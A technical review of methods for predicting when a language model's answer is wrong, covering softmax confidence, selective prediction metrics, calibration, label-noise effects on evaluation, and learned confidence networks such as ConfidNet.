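# Learned failure predictors for language models: beyond softmax confidence

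## What is a failure predictor, and how is it judged?

A failure predictor is a learned function that scores how likely another model's answer is to be wrong. Many predictors instead output the chance that the answer is right, which gives the same information. The predictor is usually far smaller than the other model. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the text alone gives a reader little warning. A score on each answer lets a system hold back doubtful answers or send them to a person.

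A language model already produces scores of this kind without extra computation, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text it writes. Training a separate predictor only makes sense if it does better than those probabilities. That comparison depends on the measure used, since a score can do very well on one measure and be useless on another.

### From question to probability

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight Meta model that researchers in this field use heavily, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 32 layers,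 and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one raw score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these raw scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a model had only three tokens to choose from, with raw scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them .67, .24 and .09. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that its outputs are chances of being right, though people tend to read them that way because they are positive and sum to one.

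On a multiple-choice question, the softmax confidence is the probability of the chosen option. For free text, the usual definition is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*). That product shrinks with length. Three tokens at .9 each give .73 and ten give .35, even though no single token is more doubtful. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, raise a further problem for image captions, which applies to any open-ended text. The set of possible sentences is unbounded, so softmax cannot normalise over it, and many of the sentences mean the same thing. Measuring "the model's own confidence" in a free-text answer therefore requires choosing among several possible scores.

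### Answering or abstaining

Such a score is mainly used for selective prediction, which means answering when confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, and gives it the form that later work uses. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f makes the prediction and g determines whether to output it. The paper is theoretical and covers problems where a perfect classifier exists. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies the pair to deep image classifiers. It uses the trained network unchanged as f, while g compares the largest softmax output with a threshold. Its procedure searches a labelled sample for a threshold that keeps the error rate under a chosen level with high probability. On ImageNet,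 a large benchmark of photographs, the procedure guaranteed 2% top-5 error (the right class missing from the network's five best guesses) with probability 99.9%, while answering for almost 60% of the images.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the same construction for language models, using an uncertainty score instead of the softmax output. A failure predictor can supply that score.

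Two quantities describe what happens at a given threshold. Write N for the number of questions, A for the set that the system answers, and e_i for an indicator that is 1 when answer i is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

coverage = |A| / N

selective risk = (1 / |A|) × Σ e_i, summed over the answers in A

Take ten answers. Seven are right, with scores .95, .92, .90, .85, .80, .70 and .60. Three are wrong, with scores .93, .65 and .40. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives this:

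| Lowest score accepted | That answer is | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | right | 10% | 0% |
| .93 | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| .92 | right | 30% | 33% |
| .90 | right | 40% | 25% |
| .85 | right | 50% | 20% |
| .80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| .70 | right | 70% | 14% |
| .65 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| .60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| .40 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Answering every question gives a 30% error rate. Answering only the half with the highest confidence lowers it to 20%, all from one confident error at .93. Raising the threshold further increases the error rate until the threshold passes .93, when the rate drops to zero.

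Selective risk is hard to interpret without knowing coverage. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models. The first attempts only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). We can't tell from these figures which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

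### Measures of ranking

Choosing a threshold means deciding how much error to tolerate, so researchers mostly want a measure that covers all thresholds. The common one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every threshold, the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers make 7 × 3 = 21 right–wrong pairs. One right answer scores above the error at .93, six score above the error at .65, and all seven score above the one at .40. The right answer therefore scores higher in 14 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

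Six of the seven misordered pairs involve the confident error. If that answer had scored .30 instead of .93, AUROC would be 20/21, or 0.95. No single answer changes AUROC this much on a large test set, but a cluster of confident errors lowers it by as much.

AUROC gives every pair equal weight, wherever it falls in the list. For a system that answers only the fifth of questions it is most confident about, the top of the list matters most. The risk–coverage curve, which plots the last two columns of the table against each other, shows the error rate for each fraction of questions answered. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives an example in which an image classifier errs on 29% of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Rejecting the half with the lowest softmax confidence reduces the error rate on the rest to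 about 6%. A perfect ordering would have reached zero errors at 71% coverage.

They summarise the curve by its area, AURC, where lower is better. For the ten answers, the average of the selective-risk column is 0.24. The error at .93 contributes 0.19 of this because it is included at nine of the ten coverage levels. AURC also depends on how often the model is wrong. Even a perfect ordering of these ten answers has an AURC of 0.06, and a less accurate model would have a higher minimum. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract this minimum and report the excess, here 0.17.

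*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC still doesn't measure what users intend, and proposes AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all questions instead of the number answered. This reduces the penalty for errors near the top of the ranking. The ten answers score 0.13, where the best possible score is 0.06, and the confident error makes up about 70% of the total, compared with about 80% under AURC.

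For some applications, an alarm is more useful than a ranking. Suppose the system flags every answer that scores below .70. It flags three, and two of them are wrong. Precision on errors (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) is 2/3. Recall on errors (the share of wrong answers that are flagged) is also 2/3. To catch the third error, which scores .93, the system would have to flag nine of the ten answers, and precision would fall to 1/3.

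Precision can mislead because it depends on the model's error rate. The alarm described above flags two thirds of wrong answers and one in seven right answers. If a model errs only 3% of the time, an alarm with the same rates would raise 20 true alarms and about 139 false ones in 1,000 answers, a precision of 13%. AUROC would be the same for both models, so a predictor with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

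### Measures of calibration

Halving every score in the example leaves AUROC and AURC unchanged, because they depend only on the order of the scores. That is fine for setting a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that a confidence score used for rejection has to rank predictions coherently but need not be a probability. Someone who reads .90 as "90% likely to be right" also needs the scores to be calibrated.

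The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Naeini and colleagues. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

ECE is too sensitive to the choice of bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, the ten answers have an ECE of 0.20. With two bins of five answers each, the same scores have an ECE of 0.07, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others in the same bin. Ten answers are too few for a reliable ECE, but the choice of bins still affects the result in larger samples.

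ECE can be zero even when a score carries no information about individual answers. Suppose seven of ten answers are right and all ten get a score of 0.7. The score is perfectly calibrated, but every right answer ties with every wrong one. AUROC is therefore 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the score can't help choose which answers to withhold.

A model can attempt about the right proportion of questions and still misjudge which ones it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of maths questions and could solve 81.8% of the full set. Only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, whereas attempting every question would have been the correct decision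 81.8% of the time.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.18 for the original ten scores and 0.21 for the constant 0.7. It depends on both calibration and ranking, so an improvement could come from either. Recalibration that keeps the order of the scores can lower ECE and the Brier score, but it cannot improve the ranking.

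### Where the right-or-wrong labels come from

All of these measures require knowing which three answers are wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) observes that this is trivial in image classification, where researchers can compare the predicted class with the recorded one. For free text, they need a procedure for deciding whether "the French capital" matches "Paris", and they mostly automate it.

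*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviews 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 26 used a language model as judge, 19 used word-overlap measures such as ROUGE, 14 used exact or fuzzy string matching, and 6 used human labels (some papers used more than one method). Of the 61 papers with automated labels, 14 had checked them against human judgments.

String matching errs mainly by rejecting right answers. *TinyV* (2025) describes a maths checker that marks "f(x)=2x" wrong because the reference answer has spaces in it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker in the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) wrongly rejected 10.4% of answers and wrongly accepted none. Matching also has no category for a reply that is neither right nor wrong. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that 4% of Gemma-2-2b-it's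 replies to PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure entities, asked for clarification instead of answering, for instance about which of several entities with the same name the question meant. Fuzzy matching counted all of these replies as errors.

For code, the label comes from running unit tests, so it is only as reliable as the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) took 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and rejected 2,184 of them (20%) with stronger tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 26% of passing patches in another such collection were wrong and a further 37% were undetermined. It also found that the tests could reject correct solutions on 55% of 2,001 audited tasks. Tests for programming contests are written to break wrong solutions, and they are much better at catching them. *Precise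 Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found 4 bad patches among 216 that had passed tests of this kind.

A judging model can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but its labels depend on the criterion in the prompt. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) collected human labels for 900 answers by three small open-weight models to general-knowledge questions. Two human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of .81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On Llama-3-8B's answers, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels was .31 when it was prompted to check whether the reference answer supported everything in the reply, and .78 when it was prompted to check whether the reply contained anything false. Under the stricter prompt, it marked 110 of the 300 replies as wrong when they were right. Many right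 answers add true details that a short reference lacks.

Some labels describe a question rather than a single answer. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers per question and counted a maths question as solvable if any was correct. For multiple-choice questions they required three correct answers, because guessing succeeds too often. A predictor trained on such labels estimates whether the model can solve the question, not whether a particular answer is correct.

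### How label errors change the measurements

Suppose that, among the ten answers above, the "wrong" one scored .93 was actually correct, but a string matcher marked it wrong because of its formatting. Correcting that one label puts 15 of 16 pairs in order, raises AUROC from 0.67 to 0.94, and lowers the error rate in the top half from 20% to zero.

Wrong benchmark labels can change which predictor scores better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6 on 240 items from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Both judges contradicted the benchmark's label on 26 items, and human reviewers agreed with the judges on 24 of them. Correcting 28 of the 240 labels reversed which judge looked better on both the Brier score and ECE. When a good predictor is very sure that an answer is right but the label marks it wrong, the label is worth rechecking.

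Whether label errors merely blur a comparison or bias it depends on whether they are related to the score. Let a be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and b the share marked wrong that are really right. If the mistakes are independent of the score once the true correctness is given, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78. Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the methods stays the same, apart from noise.

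Santilli and colleagues show that the ranking of predictors can change when the labelling errors and the score share a cause, and they identify answer length as one such cause. Multiplied token probabilities are lower for long answers, and the common F1 version of ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure used for labelling, also favours short ones. With labels of this kind, counting the tokens in an answer competed with proper uncertainty methods, but it came last with labels from a judging model.

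This seems to hurt good scores most. Ilia and Aziz compared seven uncertainty scores under human and automated labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the best score had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and lost 0.11 on average even under the automated judges that agreed well with people. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, the worst score's AUROC rose by 0.29 under the poorest judges. They labelled only 100 answers per setting, so the figures are rough, but the pattern recurs across most of their settings.

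Label errors affect a learned predictor twice, because it is trained on the labels as well as scored against them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) corrupted 15% of the training labels and found that fine-tuned detectors degraded more than ones that were only given a few examples in the prompt. A predictor can also learn the labelling tendencies of the judge that labelled its training data. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini and then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel the test answers. Every method's average AUROC fell by between 0.013 and 0.024. Gaps of that size between papers that used different judges are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

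Checking labels by hand takes less work than its rarity suggests. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* reports that its small samples were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) cleaned up 455 TriviaQA questions by reviewing only the 199 where at least one system's answer did not exactly match the reference. But agreement with people is an incomplete test of a judge, because Ilia and Aziz found that judges with nearly the same accuracy could rank the seven scores quite differently.

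## Why is softmax confidence not enough, and can calibration repair it?

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established softmax confidence as the baseline that a learned failure predictor has to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers, recorded the largest softmax probability for each test example, and used AUROC to measure how well it separated right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. For their text classifiers, it ranged from 0.82 for telling positive film reviews from negative ones to 0.96 for labelling parts of speech in newspaper text.

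The probabilities themselves were misleading. The MNIST network's average confidence was 86% on the digits it got wrong. Average confidence on errors was 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. Even when given random noise, the MNIST network identified a particular digit with 91% confidence. Ranking predictions by confidence worked only because correct predictions scored even higher than errors.

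### Why wrong answers get high probabilities

Softmax confidence can be high even for errors, partly because of how it is calculated. It is the largest of the class probabilities, so with two classes it can't fall below 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits (the raw scores that go into softmax) into large differences in probability. With two classes, a logit difference of 3 gives 95% confidence and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

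Training pushes confidence up further. A classifier learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gives the correct class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that a large network eventually classifies nearly all its training examples correctly and can then lower the loss just by becoming more confident. Raising p from .90 to .99 cuts the loss on an example from 0.105 to 0.010. The extra confidence carries over to new examples, including those the network gets wrong.

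Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. During part of the training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on the test data got worse, so the network was getting better at picking the class but worse at assigning probabilities. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, as were those trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these factors cause overconfidence.

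A language model has a further problem because it learns to predict which token comes next, and a falsehood that people often repeat is a likely continuation. A high probability may therefore reflect how common a claim is in the training data, whether or not the claim is true.

In free text, softmax confidence also depends on how many ways an answer can be worded. Suppose a model splits 90% of its probability equally among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each wording gets 30%. On another question, it puts 60% on a single wrong name. The wrong answer then scores twice as high as any wording of the right one, although the right answer has more probability in total.

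The usual correction for length, dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, can hide a single doubtful word. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token sentence each have a probability of .99 and the tenth, a person's name, has .10. The product of the probabilities is .09, which reflects the doubt about the name, but the per-token average (the geometric mean) is .79.

### Other scores from the output

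Several other output-side signals avoid some of these problems, and later experiments use them as baselines for learned predictors.

| Score | Definition | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, or that sum divided by their number | None |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i log p_i over the answer options or the possible next tokens; higher means more doubt | None |
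| Stated confidence | A number that the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is | A few tokens |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct | One short pass |
| Sample agreement | Share of repeated samples that match the answer | Several full answers |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of repeated samples with the same meaning | Several full answers, plus the grouping |

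Entropy depends on the whole distribution, while softmax confidence depends only on its largest probability. The distributions (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) have the same softmax confidence, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.24 nats. For free text, researchers usually average the entropy over the positions in the answer.

P(True) turns a free-text answer into a two-way choice. The model can spell "True" in several ways, so an implementation adds up the probability of the variants:

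P(True) = p(all spellings of "True") / [p(all spellings of "True") + p(all spellings of "False")]

Stated confidence sounds similar, but the model has to write its number as text, and nothing forces that number to match its token probabilities.

Semantic entropy addresses the wording problem by grouping samples by meaning, usually with another language model, before computing entropy. Suppose ten samples are all worded differently, but seven mean Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Grouping them by meaning lowers it to 0.80. Both semantic entropy and sample agreement miss self-consistent errors, where every sample gives the same wrong answer.

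### Asking the model to check itself

P(True) needs a second pass through the model, so it should beat the scores that the first pass already provides. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two on five small open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Phalod took the option with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one, and applied softmax to the options' averages to get a baseline confidence. The same model then judged the chosen answer, which gave P(True).

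On ARC-Challenge, the second look cut Qwen2.5-7B's error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% and raised its AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. With a 10% limit on the error rate, the model could answer 46% of the questions instead of fewer than 1%.

The baseline in this comparison was very weak. Qwen2.5-7B got 39.8% of all the questions wrong, and dropping the fifth with the lowest averaged score reduced the error rate by only about three points. The summed log-probability, which also needs no second pass, had an error rate of 23.5% at 80% coverage, lower than P(True). The two figures are not strictly comparable because summing can change which option wins, and Phalod scored that method on the answers summing selected. Part of its advantage may therefore come from better answers instead of better confidence, though someone deploying the system would care about the error rate either way. At 50%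 coverage, P(True) had the lower error rate, 12.1% against 14.8%.

Asking the model to check its answer helped much less on TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, while summed log-probability lowered it to 37.5%. The gap was wider at 50% coverage, where the error rate was 35.1% with the check and 25.7% with summed log-probability. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.548 or 0.620, depending on the wording of the verification prompt. For TinyLlama, AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so P(True) was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

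Phalod suggests that a model may detect fragile reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, but adds that the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. The explanation is plausible because a misconception in the training data that makes a wrong answer probable should also make "True" probable when the model checks that answer. Larger size seems to help within the Qwen family. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC of P(True) on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.77 to 0.89, while the baseline's stayed at about 0.56. Self-checking did not help an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but that model answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to guessing, so its result is weak evidence about self-checking.

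### What rescaling can change

Overconfidence looks like something that rescaling could fix. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. To calibrate a classifier, a user collects labelled examples that the model did not train on and picks the temperature T that minimises cross-entropy on them. Overfitting is unlikely because the method fits only one number, and Guo and colleagues found that it was often the best of those they compared. But if the calibration set is small, the model can get every example right, and the fit then drives T towards zero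 and the model's confidence in every prediction towards 1.

Fitting the temperature T corrects the model's overall level of confidence. At the best T, the average cross-entropy implied by the model's own probabilities equals its average cross-entropy on the labelled examples. This match does not show which answers are wrong.

Applying a strictly increasing function to a single score such as P(True) cannot change its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Platt scaling, which passes the score through a fitted S-shaped curve, therefore leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the curve rises. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which can turn neighbouring scores into ties but cannot reverse their order.

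Temperature scaling is more complicated when there are more than two classes. It keeps the order of the classes within each example, so the prediction stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits guarantees this. But it can change the order between examples:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 19, 0, 0, 0, 0) | .73 | .62 |
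| (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | .80 | .47 |

In the first example, only two of the six classes have more than negligible probability at either temperature. In the second, five classes have logits below the top one by the same modest margin, and a higher temperature raises the probabilities of all five. Such a reversal can't happen with only two classes, because confidence then depends only on the gap between their logits.

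Temperature scaling could therefore improve the ranking in principle. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this on image classifiers in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. A temperature fitted on held-out data made failure prediction worse. Even when they chose the temperature on the test set itself, which no real user could do, the improvement was negligible.

### Training a model to be calibrated

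Other methods change how the classifier trains, and these can do more damage. Zhu and colleagues tested several that reduce calibration error. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class somewhat below 100%. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network classifies confidently.

For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.908. Mixup lowered it to 0.869 and label smoothing to 0.819, while focal loss left it at 0.907. In the same comparison, mixup reduced ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% and focal loss reduced it to 1.6%. AUROC fell less on CIFAR-100, by about two points with label smoothing and one with mixup. Mixup improved AURC there for three of the four architectures, but in two of those three cases the excess AURC got worse, so the gain came from higher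 accuracy, not better ranking.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to the different requirements of calibration and failure prediction. Perfect calibration requires four right answers for every wrong one among predictions with a confidence of .8, while failure prediction works best when right and wrong answers never share a confidence level. The training methods lower confidence on all examples, including easy ones where high confidence was justified. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy but erases information about which examples are hard, so the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap more. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found similar harm from methods for detecting inputs that belong to none of the training classes.

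Confidence scores can be both well calibrated and good at separating right answers from wrong ones. A score of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would do both perfectly. Zhu and colleagues improved both at once by training towards "flat minima", settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. On the same CIFAR-10 network, AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.938 and ECE fell from 4.1% to 0.5%. This method requires retraining the classifier, so it can't help someone who has only a finished model.

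Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, reply that proper calibration can help failure detection in certain tasks. They argue that standard calibration methods assume overconfidence, while many recent image models are underconfident. With an underconfident model, too many correct predictions go to a human for checking. They give each class its own temperature, adjusted for how over- or underconfident the model is on that class. For one underconfident network on ImageNet, a single temperature reduced ECE from 17.4% to 8.9%, and separate temperatures reduced it to 0.8%. They report that their method also improves failure detection.

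This reply is compatible with the result on ordinary temperature scaling. If a model is equally underconfident everywhere, a user can lower the threshold to compensate. But if it is underconfident on cats and overconfident on dogs, correcting each class separately can rank right answers above wrong ones, because the correction uses information about the classes that the original score lacked.

### Why language models guess confidently

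Language models tend to start out well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. Mattei and Loureiro cite a 2025 study by Nakkiran and colleagues which found that writing out reasoning before the answer also harms calibration.

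Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, so if scaling some of the probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, training should learn to do so. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model calibrated in this sense must still make some errors on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of such questions wrong.

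Unlike cross-entropy training, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else pushes a model's probabilities towards certainty even when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 60 to 40. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of .60, but the expected reward is highest when the model always answers A, which means giving it a probability of 1.

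The same scoring discourages models from abstaining. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns .30 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them grade this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, an answer then has an expected score of

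p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = .9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and the 30% guess has an expected score of −6.

The argument explains why a model would guess in a confident tone, but the model's outputs may still show signs of doubt. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each date looks like a fact on its own, but checking whether the samples agree would flag all three.

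### Confident errors in 2026 models

Current models still make many of their errors at high confidence. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 9,852 items. The models had to decide whether a text contained a given type of error, such as a false fact or a violated instruction. Five were decision models, which choose between fixed labels instead of writing text. They included JEV, the judge from the previous section, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The sixth was GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary generative model.

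GPT-6 Sol had a confidence of at least .90 in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. Errors were roughly three times as common in the remaining 12%, so the score is informative, but a system that rechecked only that 12% would miss most of the errors. GPT-6 Luna made 47% of its errors at a confidence of .90 or above, and each of the other four decision models made between 10% and 30% of its errors there.

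These numbers are not all softmax confidences. The decision models return a probability for each label through their interfaces, and some providers describe it as already calibrated. GPT-6 Sol's score is a stated confidence, since the model wrote down its own estimates. Liu and colleagues warn that this difference keeps the values from being fully comparable, so the study can't show that GPT-6 Sol's internal probabilities are worse than those of the decision models.

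Among the decision models, whose scores are more alike, confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones with an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.73. Recalibrating them would also take more than fitting one temperature per model, because the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 7 points on factual contradictions and by 14 on violated instructions, so a correction fitted on the first task would probably leave the models overconfident on the second.

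## Did learned confidence networks beat softmax in image classification?

Rescaling uses only the probabilities that a classifier outputs. Earlier layers may contain signs of error that are missing from those probabilities, and a second network could learn to detect them. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a network for image classifiers, called ConfidNet. On the paper's datasets, ConfidNet separated correct predictions from wrong ones slightly better than softmax confidence did. Later benchmarks on a wider range of images found no consistent advantage.

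### How ConfidNet works

ConfidNet starts from a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. It takes the features that the classifier's last layer uses to compute the logits and passes them through five dense layers. A sigmoid then turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

The target for this score is the true class probability, the softmax probability that the frozen classifier gives to the correct class. The label of each training image says which class that is. Training then minimises the average squared gap between score and target:

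loss = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − t_i)²

where c_i is ConfidNet's score for image i and t_i is the true class probability. In use there is no label, so the score has to serve as an estimate of the missing probability.

The features come from convolutional layers trained to tell classes apart, so they may not be ideal for spotting errors. Changing those layers would change the classifier's predictions, so Corbière and colleagues copy them and fine-tune the copy together with the dense layers. They use a low learning rate and turn off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. The original classifier still makes the predictions, so every image must pass through two sets of convolutional layers, which roughly doubles the computation.

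### What the target guarantees

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of .90 to a wrong class and .05 to the true class. Its softmax confidence is .90, but the true class probability is .05. When a prediction is right, the two numbers are equal. Using the true class probability instead of softmax confidence therefore lowers the scores of wrong predictions without changing the scores of right ones.

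Two guarantees follow from the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Let K be the number of classes.

- If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2 between them. None of them can exceed the true class, so the prediction is right.
- If the true class has a probability below 1/K, the others must average more than 1/K. At least one of them exceeds the true class, so the prediction is wrong.

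In the example, the true class's probability of .05 is below 1/4, so the prediction must be wrong. If that probability is between 1/4 and 1/2, the prediction could be right or wrong. For example, with the true class listed first, the probabilities (.40, .35, .15, .10) give a right prediction and (.40, .45, .10, .05) give a wrong one. This uncertain range disappears with two classes and runs from .01 to .50 with 100 classes. Corbière and colleagues found that right and wrong predictions overlapped very little in this range in practice.

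The guarantees apply to the true class probability itself, not to ConfidNet's estimate of it. Squared error is lowest when the score for an image equals the average true class probability of all images with the same features. If p_k is the classifier's probability for class k, and q_k is the actual chance that k is correct given those features, the best possible score is

Σ_k q_k × p_k

If the classifier's probabilities match the actual chances, so that every q_k equals p_k, the best score is the sum of the squared probabilities, which anyone can compute from the softmax output without training a second network. In the example, that sum is .90² + .05² + .03² + .02² = .81, so ConfidNet would give the error a high score too. It could give a score near .05 only if images with these features nearly always belonged to the class that got .05. ConfidNet can therefore add information only where the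 classifier's probabilities are wrong in a way that its features reveal.

### The first results

Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with softmax confidence and two other methods. One of these, Monte Carlo dropout, leaves dropout on at test time, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the softmax outputs. They used the entropy of that average as the score.

Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares an image with the training images. It first drops training points that are outliers in their class, then divides the image's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. If the nearest cat is 2 units away and the nearest image from any other class is a dog 6 units away, a prediction of "cat" scores 3 and a prediction of "dog" scores 0.33.

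The table gives AUROC first and then the area under the precision–recall curve for errors. The second measure averages precision on errors over all levels of recall, and for a random score it is about equal to the error rate.

| Images and network | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.971 / 0.377 | 0.972 / 0.382 | 0.975 / 0.522 | 0.978 / 0.574 |
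| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.986 / 0.351 | 0.987 / 0.385 | 0.982 / 0.359 | 0.988 / 0.459 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.932 / 0.482 | 0.929 / 0.439 | 0.922 / 0.433 | 0.934 / 0.507 |
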